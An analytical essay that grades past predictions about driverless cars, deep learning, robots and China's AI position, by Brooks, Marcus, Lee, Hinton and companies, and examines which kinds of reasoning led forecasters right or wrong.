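For years Rodney Brooks's forecasts seemed to be holding up extremely well. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, he wrote that none had yet proved too pessimistic and that he worried about having been too optimistic. By January 2023 he counted 14 as accurate, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones*. In the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he stopped using his long tables and scored seven more forecasts before they were due. He marked six as correct and one, about space tourism, as too optimistic.

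The scores in the table for his main forecasts about driverless vehicles don't rely on his own marks. A forecast that something will happen no earlier than a given year is right if it hasn't happened before that year.

| Forecast | No earlier than | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane only for driverless cars | 2021 | None exists | Right |
| A driverless taxi service with fixed stops in a major US city | 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020 | Wrong by under three months, if suburbs count |
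| Driverless package delivery in a small part of a major US city | 2023 | Nuro began delivering pizzas in part of Houston in April 2021 | Wrong, if a pizza counts as a package |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo was in three at the start of 2025 | Right |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 14 cities in September 2026 | Still open, but almost certain to be right |
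| A driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city | 2032 | Waymo offered this in San Francisco by 2024 | Wrong |

Brooks was far more accurate than the companies about the size of fleets and the number of cities. He also collected 20 predictions about self-driving cars by executives and others. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those came true on time.

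The forecast for 2032 is his clearest failure. He specified a driverless taxi service in a major city with "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off points, even if it covered only part of the city. In January 2025 he accepted that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. But he declined to count it because the cars rely on remote assistance. He added that they choose where to stop and rarely drop him at his door.

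Brooks is right that remote assistance makes the service less independent than many people imagined in 2018, and more expensive to run. But the forecast didn't mention remote help, and no one in the car or elsewhere is driving it in the ordinary sense. He has also applied the objection inconsistently. When he marked the forecast about 50 cities as correct, he chose to "allow that watered down system" to count as driverless because the forecast would hold anyway. By the same definition, the forecast for 2032 is wrong. His complaint about drop-off points is stronger, but human taxi drivers also sometimes stop around the corner, and passengers can still choose almost any destination in the area.

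He may be repeating the mistake with Tesla. In 2025 he predicted that only Waymo and Zoox would determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States over the following decade, and that "no one else matters". Tesla has since grown rapidly in Texas and Florida, which makes this doubtful, though the decade has just begun.

### Brooks on AI and robots

Brooks correctly predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. In January 2019, MIT Technology Review published an analysis of 25 years of research papers suggesting that the era might be coming to an end. But OpenAI released GPT-3, a deep learning model, in 2020, and nearly all of AI's major results since then have also come from deep learning.

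Brooks also predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers about it. He counts this as right, because language models became the main subject in AI in 2023 and the paper that introduced the transformer dates from 2017. He admits he had no idea it would be language models, and a year earlier he had suspected neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules.

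The timing of Brooks's forecast was impressive, but language models are deep neural networks, not something beyond deep learning. Brooks himself describes them as built from the same simple units with many more layers. As worded, the forecast is still open until the end of 2027. Someone else should probably have graded his predictions, because he reads "driverless" strictly, which keeps Waymo from counting against him, and "beyond deep learning" loosely, which lets him count language models as a success.

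He judged one of his own forecasts too harshly. He had expected companies to deploy a conversational agent in 2025 that could keep track of long-term context and did not fall into repetitive patterns. In January 2026 he called this too optimistic, because language models have no lasting memory of their own. But in April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. This memory is imperfect and stored outside the model, but he had not specified in the original forecast where the memory had to be.

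His forecasts about robots have held up best. He predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, and that before 2028 no robot would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing. By the summer of 2026 he had seen neither. He now thinks even these dates were too optimistic.

### Why no-earlier-than forecasts are easier to win

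A forecast that something will happen by 2028 can fail in many ways. The technology may not work, the money may run out, or regulators may object. Any of these problems makes the opposite forecast more likely to be correct.

An invented example shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose a technology has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. The chance that it stays away for ten years is 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%. Three people who know nothing more about it could then make these forecasts:

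| Forecast | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| Not within ten years | 74% |
| Within ten years | 26% |
| In the eighth, ninth or tenth year | 7% |

The first person is likely to look wise and the third foolish, although they had the same information. If the technology were more likely to arrive, the first person's advantage would shrink or reverse.

A forecast that something will happen no earlier than a given date also can't be marked wrong because the date was too early. Brooks predicted that it would be at least 2032 before people landed on Mars and used cargo sent there in advance. He now considers that date wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark the forecast as "not wrong" when 2032 arrives. It will count as a success even if the landing happens in 2080, although 2032 would then have been a poor date to plan around.

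So the number of forecasts that Brooks got right means little by itself. His forecasts were still useful, because many of them contradicted what companies were telling the public and investors. His 2018 prediction that driverless taxis would not reach ten major cities before 2025 contradicted GM, Lyft and Tesla, and anybody who relied on it would have avoided an expensive mistake. He took a bigger risk when he predicted that no driverless taxi service would let riders choose their destination freely before 2032, since that ruled out such a service for 14 years, and the forecast failed.

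Brooks explains his general caution in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He argues that people confuse the speed of research, which can seem very fast once an idea works, with the much slower speed at which businesses adopt it. He thinks even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread. Driverless taxis have spread slowly since the first demonstrations, which supports his view, but ChatGPT grew rapidly.

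### Marcus's ten limits of deep learning

Brooks had also predicted that the technical press would begin to report the limits of deep learning by 2018. In the same month Marcus, then at New York University, listed ten of these limits in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018). He argued that the method needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, and could not represent the nested structure of sentences. He thought it also struggled to draw inferences, use prior knowledge, identify causes and cope with changing conditions, and that it was opaque, hard to trust and hard to engineer with.

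He had good evidence for many of these at the time. In one experiment he cites, researchers added an irrelevant sentence to each passage in a reading test, and the average accuracy of 16 programs fell from 75% to 36%.

Of the limits Marcus described, AI has most clearly overcome those on inference and common sense. He gave examples of questions that people answer without any training, such as whether pushing a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning. Ordinary chatbots now answer them easily. They also distinguish "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary", a pair he had used to illustrate the problem with inference. He proposed an American school science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds as a challenge for future systems, and in 2019 a program from the Allen Institute for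 AI correctly answered more than 90% of the exam's multiple-choice questions that had no diagrams.

His point about data was half right. He invented the word "schmister" for a sister between 10 and 21 and noted that people can use it after hearing the definition once, whereas deep learning had no way to learn from a definition. Since GPT-3, language models have been able to use a made-up word after one explanation, but they learn to do this by training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

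Developers still can't fully explain why a model gives a particular answer, and models still produce confident-sounding falsehoods. In 2023 the investor Reid Hoffman offered to bet that these errors, known as hallucinations, would disappear within three months, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). The sceptic Gary Marcus proposed a stake of $100,000 and would have won, but Hoffman declined. A robot that can assemble furniture from the instructions, another of Marcus's proposed challenges, is also not yet in ordinary use.

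Marcus cared most about whether networks could go beyond their training examples. In 1997 he trained small networks on even binary numbers to output whatever number he entered. The networks handled new even numbers but failed on odd ones, returning 14 when given 15. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so they had learned that the last digit is always 0. He thought the same weakness was behind many of the problems on his list, and in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he still treated it as the most important flaw of language models.

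### The "wall" and Marcus's reply

Marcus concluded from these limits that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". If he meant that progress would soon slow greatly, he was wrong, because the method's largest advances came after 2018. But he gave no date and wrote "may well", so a defender could say he never made a firm prediction.

In a forecast that is easier to check, he warned that if self-driving cars disappointed people, the whole field could suffer a sharp fall in popularity and funding, as it had in the 1970s. The cars disappointed people for several years, and Ford, Uber and Lyft gave up developing them, but investment in AI as a whole grew enormously.

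Marcus has conceded little. Two years after his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he wrote in *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he would raise the same concerns again. In early 2025 he called the 2022 essay "bang on" in most respects, though he admitted that he had not anticipated how well OpenAI's research assistant, Deep Research, might work. Writing in Fortune (2025), he argued that scaling laws are only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's Law arguably has. This is true, but it doesn't show that they have stopped holding.

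The Riemann proof is the hardest result for Marcus to reconcile with his views, because no model could have copied it from its training data. He called it "truly, genuinely amazing", but argued that current AI could not have done it without Alpöge and that the proof does not mean AI has reached general intelligence. Both points may be correct. But in 2018 he wrote that automated scientific discovery was one of the areas where AI should ultimately contribute most, and he feared that the field's focus on deep learning would prevent AI from making that contribution. The field kept that focus, and its models are now making major discoveries in mathematics.

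Marcus's main recommendation looks better than his main warning. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules and are good at logic. Claude, a neural network, wrote the Riemann proof in Lean, and a symbolic program checked every line. Nobody had to build symbolic rules into the network itself, which Marcus had suggested doing, but without Lean, nobody could practically have known whether the proof's 17.4 million lines were correct.

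## Which ways of reasoning led to right and wrong predictions

Forecasters who disagreed about AI often reasoned in similar ways. Some extended a trend, for example, while others saw a machine do one task and concluded that it would soon do a whole job. Some of these inferences had known weaknesses by 2018, so poor reasoning can be roughly separated from bad luck.

### The predictions sorted by inference

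The table lists each prediction under its main inference, although several relied on more than one. In the last column, "date" means events have moved in the predicted direction, but faster or slower than the forecaster said. "Direction" means events went the other way or somebody other than the forecaster expected came out ahead. "Unclear" means too little has happened to tell.

| Inference | Prediction | Verdict | Error |
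|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | More training data will keep making models better (Hestness and colleagues) | Right | None |
| Extending a measured trend | General methods that use computation will win (Sutton) | Right | None |
| Extending a measured trend | Training compute will keep doubling every 3.4 months (popular reading of OpenAI) | Wrong | Date |
| Relying on the current main input | User data will decide who leads in AI (Lee) | Wrong | Direction |
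| Relying on the current main input | Tesla's data will make it first with driverless cars (its admirers) | Wrong | Direction |
| Ranking by human difficulty | AI can automate mental tasks that take a second (Ng) | Right for recognising speech, faces and spam | None |
| Ranking by human difficulty | Machines will replace roofers well before writers (Frey and Osborne) | Wrong | Direction |
| Ranking by human difficulty | Robots will fold laundry as well as people by 2022 (surveyed researchers) | Wrong | Date |
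| Ranking by human difficulty | AI will match the best Putnam entrants by 2050 (surveyed researchers) | Right but sooner than said | Date |
| From demonstration to mass use | 10 million cars with nobody driving by 2020 (popular reading of Business Insider) | Wrong | Date |
| From demonstration to mass use | Large job losses among truck drivers by the early 2020s (many commentators) | Wrong | Direction |
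| From demonstration to mass use | Driverless fleets will provide 95% of passenger miles by 2030 (RethinkX) | Still open, almost certain to be wrong | Date |
| From task to whole job | Telemarketers will be among the first to lose their jobs (Lee) | Right, mostly for other reasons | None |
| From task to whole job | Hospitals should stop training radiologists (Hinton) | Wrong | Direction |
| From task to whole job | AI will replace half of all jobs by 2027 (Lee) | Still open, almost certain to be wrong | Unclear |
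| Leadership from totals | China will catch up in AI around 2023 (Lee) | Wrong | Unclear |
| Leadership from totals | China will lead internet AI by 60–40 in 2023 (Lee) | Wrong | Date |
| Leadership from totals | China's share of business AI will reach 30% in 2023 (Lee) | Wrong | Unclear |
| Leadership from totals | China will lead perception AI by 80–20 in 2023 (Lee) | Right | None |
| Holding policy constant | China will surpass the United States around 2025 (popular reading of Schmidt) | Wrong | Unclear |
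| Holding policy constant | The two countries will be level in autonomous AI in 2023 (Lee) | Right, mostly for other reasons | None |
| Forecasting one's own product | Robotaxis in several dense cities in 2019 (GM) | Right but later than said | Date |
| Forecasting one's own product | A Tesla will drive itself across the country by the end of 2017 (Musk) | Right but later than said | Date |
| Forecasting one's own product | Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 (Musk) | Wrong | Date |
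| Forecasting one's own product | About a million driverless trips a day from 2020 (Waymo) | Wrong | Date |
| Forecasting one's own product | High-volume car with no steering wheel in 2021 (Ford) | Wrong | Date |
| Forecasting one's own product | Most Lyft rides driverless by 2021 (Zimmer) | Wrong | Date |
| Forecasting one's own product | All Lyft rides driverless by 2026 (Zimmer) | Wrong | Date |
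| Forecasting one's own product | Private car ownership all but over in big cities by 2025 (Zimmer) | Wrong | Unclear |

Six of the 29 predictions were right, two of them mostly for reasons the forecaster had not given.

### Trends and inputs

Two of the three predictions that extended an already measured trend were right, and the method had a famous earlier success. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in a 1995 textbook, charted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

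The risk of assuming that exponential growth will continue was already known in 2018. In an essay on seven common mistakes in predicting AI, Brooks (2017) recalled charting how much storage Apple's iPod music player offered for about $400. It had doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Continued doubling would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Growth had stopped once an iPod could hold anyone's whole music collection. Brooks also warned that exponential growth can hit a physical limit, or may never have been exponential. OpenAI's trend in computing power slowed largely because of cost, which a reader could have foreseen in 2018.

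Another way of reasoning was to assume that whatever the current method needed most would stay decisive. Both predictions made this way were wrong about the direction of change rather than its timing. In a 1963 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described the general problem. He wrote that people prophesy from past trends, so they predict faster trains and miss the sudden changes. A more specific warning came in October 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became stronger at Go than AlphaGo without studying any human games. A careful reader in 2018 could therefore have doubted that labelled data would stay decisive, though hardly anyone could have known that language models would be the main reason it didn't.

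The same inference worked for computing power, which was a key input in 2018 and still is. The inference is more reliable for inputs that many methods share. Nearly every method benefits from more computing power, whereas labelled data matters most to supervised learning.

### What people find hard

Forecasters who ranked tasks by how hard people find them got one prediction out of four right, and another came true about 24 years earlier than predicted. This method's weakness was clearest in manual work. Herbert Simon in 1960 and Hans Moravec in 1988 had already given reasons to expect people to keep an advantage in physical tasks.

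A news graphic in 2017 suggested that robots would reduce the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from 1 million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. Brooks checked this by asking how many robots were doing this work and how many realistic demonstrations there had been. Both answers were zero. Anybody could have asked the same questions about roofers. But the check would have been misleading about writers, because in 2017 no program could write a competent essay on request either.

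Ng's rule used how hard a task is for people as a guide to what AI could do. This was useful because it matched what supervised learning was good at, and it became less useful when the method changed.

### From a demonstration to mass use

Three predictions were that a machine which already worked would be widely used within a few years. None has come true. A 1982 Fortune article cited by Muehlhauser had already described this mistake as the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple system succeed and assume it is the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine.

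A van built by a German university team drove itself for 20 kilometres along a public freeway in 1987. Brooks pointed out in 2017 that nobody had yet deployed self-driving vehicles.

Mass use sometimes does follow quickly, as it did with ChatGPT. Brooks also admits in his 2026 scorecard that he did not foresee how fast SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket. It had launched 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Both cases had advantages that robotaxis lacked. ChatGPT ran on devices people already owned, and users could usually ignore a bad answer. SpaceX was itself the customer for about half of the launches, so it depended less on finding other customers.

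### From a task to a whole job

Three predictions assumed that once AI does a task well, it will replace the people who do it at work. The one about telemarketers came true, but mostly for other reasons. The evidence against Hinton's advice was available when he gave it. Researchers had found in 2012 that radiologists spent only about a third of their time interpreting images.

Brooks explained why people overestimate an AI system after seeing it do one task well. A person who recognises a photograph of people playing Frisbee can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a person can eat one. An image-labelling program of 2017 could do neither, but people who saw it label the photograph tended to assume it could. Today's general-purpose models can answer his Frisbee questions, so good performance on one task is now better evidence of a system's other abilities than it was then.

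Inferring that a job will disappear because a machine can do one of its tasks works when that task makes up nearly the whole job. Automatic exchanges eliminated most telephone operators' jobs because operators spent most of their time connecting calls.

### Totals and government policy

Lee expected China to lead partly because it had so many internet users, engineers and start-ups. Three of the four forecasts that relied on totals like these were wrong. In March 2018, Ding's index already had China ahead in phone users and far behind in chips, so whether China seemed to be leading depended on which totals one counted. The fourth forecast, about perception AI, was right because its total measured something close to what Lee was predicting. Chinese companies already sold far more surveillance cameras than American ones, and he expected them to stay ahead in the market for machines that see.

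People who said that China would surpass the United States around 2025 did not account for an American response. The ban on supplying ZTE in April 2018 showed how quickly the US government could act. Lee's forecast for autonomous AI had a similar weakness, because he assumed that American authorities would remain cautious and Chinese ones permissive.

Assuming that policy won't change is often sensible, however. Anyone who assumed in 2016 that Medicare would keep requiring a physician to do the final reading of a scan would have made a better forecast about radiologists than Hinton did.

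### Companies and their own products

Companies did worst when they forecast their own products. Only two of their eight predictions came true, both late. Investors could have expected some of this. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) wrote, citing psychological research from 1994, that managers are often quite good at estimating how long a project will take, as long as they are not directly involved in it.

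Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which takes hard work and money, from "insight", which takes new ideas. They consider grind much easier to predict. They use the Riemann hypothesis as an example of insight because mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem.

Chip companies used Moore's Law to forecast their own products more successfully than carmakers forecast self-driving cars, because they had decades of experience with what each step would require. Carmakers also treated their problem as a matter of steady engineering work, but they had no comparable experience and did not know how many rare situations their engineers still had to handle.

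### What Brooks got right and wrong in 2017

Brooks described several of these weaknesses in an essay before Lee published his book and Musk promised a million robotaxis. MIT Technology Review printed a version of the essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, in October 2017, so the warnings were easy to find.

Three of the seven mistakes he describes closely match inferences in the table: trusting exponential growth, judging a machine's general ability from one performance, and expecting hardware to spread as fast as software. A fourth is overestimating a technology's short-term effects and underestimating its long-term ones. The other three concern how people imagine AI. People treat a future technology as magic with no limits, assume words such as "learn" mean the same for a program as for a person, and picture one astonishing invention arriving in an otherwise unchanged world.

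Brooks's essay predicted AI's deployment better than its capabilities. He called the success of deep learning "an isolated event" and argued that no law governed how often such advances would come. Three months later, Hestness and colleagues published curves showing that error fell predictably as data grew. Brooks also wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student after a month of lessons. This was fair in 2017, but OpenAI's Codex was writing simple programs four years later.

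### Wrong about when

Of the 23 predictions that were wrong, early, late or still open, 13 had the wrong date, five had the wrong direction and five are unclear. Twelve of the 13 wrong dates were too early, and the one for the Putnam contest was too late.

Other research has found that it is easier to predict whether something will happen than when. Fye and colleagues (2013) compared technology forecasts made by different methods. Experts' predictions were the most likely to come true eventually, but quantitative methods such as trend extension were better at predicting the date. The forecasts were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it, so the strong bias towards early dates in the table is probably not typical of technology forecasts. Many of the dates in the table came from companies that wanted to attract investors.

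If a forecast has the wrong date, people may only have to wait longer, but waiting would not have helped a hospital that had followed Hinton's advice.

### How accurate other forecasts have been

The measured accuracy of long-range forecasts depends heavily on what counts as a success. Like Fye and colleagues, Albright (2002) assessed past forecasts, reviewing 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior civilian scientists working for the US Army rated these predictions from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), giving 637 ratings in total.

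| Study | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | The event came within 30% of the time allowed, early or late | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Albright | The innovation appeared by 2000 | Under 50% overall, about 80% in computers and communication |
| Kott and Perconti | A fully tested system existed somewhere by 2020, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally | At least 76% |

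The last figure comes from a later summary, Kott and Perconti's *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025). To separate the technology from the politics, they judged predictions by whether the technology existed, since armies often wait for a conflict before putting a new technology into service. They also left out vague statements, which probably raised the score, and treated "may be possible" as "will be available", which probably lowered it.

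Whether a forecast about self-driving cars counts as correct depends heavily on the test. Kott and Perconti would count a 2016 forecast that driverless taxis would exist by 2021 as entirely true, because Waymo had a few hundred minivans near Phoenix. GM promised its fleets about two years ahead and was about three years late, so it would fail under Fye and colleagues' rule, which would have allowed a margin of only seven months.

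Albright attributes the better results in computing to steady trends in cost and performance that people could already see in 1967. This supports extending measured trends, though computing may have been unusually predictable.

People can draw opposite conclusions from similar success rates. *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes (2022), discusses how the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by three science fiction writers, often made for 50 or more years ahead. Isaac Asimov got about half right, including some that were far from obvious. Arthur C. Clarke had a similar rate with less impressive successes, and Robert Heinlein got about 35% right. Karnofsky thought this a reasonable record but conceded that there is no clear benchmark for what counts as reasonable.

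According to Linch (2022), the programmer Dan Luu (2022) reviewed a different group and judged futurists' overall record to be quite bad. Luu scored the engineer Steve Yegge at 50% and credited him with deep knowledge of his field. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones. His record has the same weakness as a long list of correct forecasts that something would not happen before a given date.

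### Forecasts of human-level AI

Research on forecasts of human-level AI is less conclusive. Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions and reported that those of experts and non-experts were almost the same. About a third of each group's dates (21 of 62 for experts, 13 of 33 for non-experts) fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

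Armstrong and Sotala's comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Several people, including Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among researchers working specifically on human-level AI, 54% of predictions put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. The samples are small, but the difference makes sense because people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to work on it.

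The collection was also narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions in a later version came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, or people one blogger had interviewed. He advised against drawing strong conclusions from any patterns in the predictions. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues still listed a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main problems, which makes it hard to check whether anyone's confidence about human-level AI is justified.

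### Few cases and a lot of hindsight

The tallies in the table are too small to establish a success rate for any inference. The result for trends, two of three predictions right, could easily be luck, because someone tossing a coin would do at least as well half the time. The companies missed all eight of their dates, but this amounts to something closer to a single failure, because all eight promises relied on driverless cars becoming ready quickly. That makes it weaker evidence than eight independent failures, which would happen only once in 256 tries if each promise had a 50% chance of being met.

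The other cases overlap as well. Thirteen of the 29 predictions concern driverless vehicles, and eight are Lee's. The rise of language models undermined both the claim about user data and the ranking of roofers above writers. If a different breakthrough had come instead, the same reasoning might have looked much better.

Hindsight affects both which predictions get examined and how their reasoning is classified. It is easy to name a fallacy after a prediction fails, and a forecaster who reasoned the same way and was right attracts less attention. Muehlhauser faced this problem when he assessed the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI research. He found it largely correct and impressive, but admitted he could never know how it would have read without knowledge of the next 50 years.

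Published predictions also leave out forecasts that people considered but decided not to make. In December 2017, with Bitcoin above $12,000, Brooks almost predicted when its price would fall to $200. He decided he knew too little about the subject and left out the forecast, which would have counted against him.

Some forecasts, such as Moore's Law and Schmidt's warning about China, may have influenced the events they predicted, so whether they came true is a poor test of the reasoning behind them.
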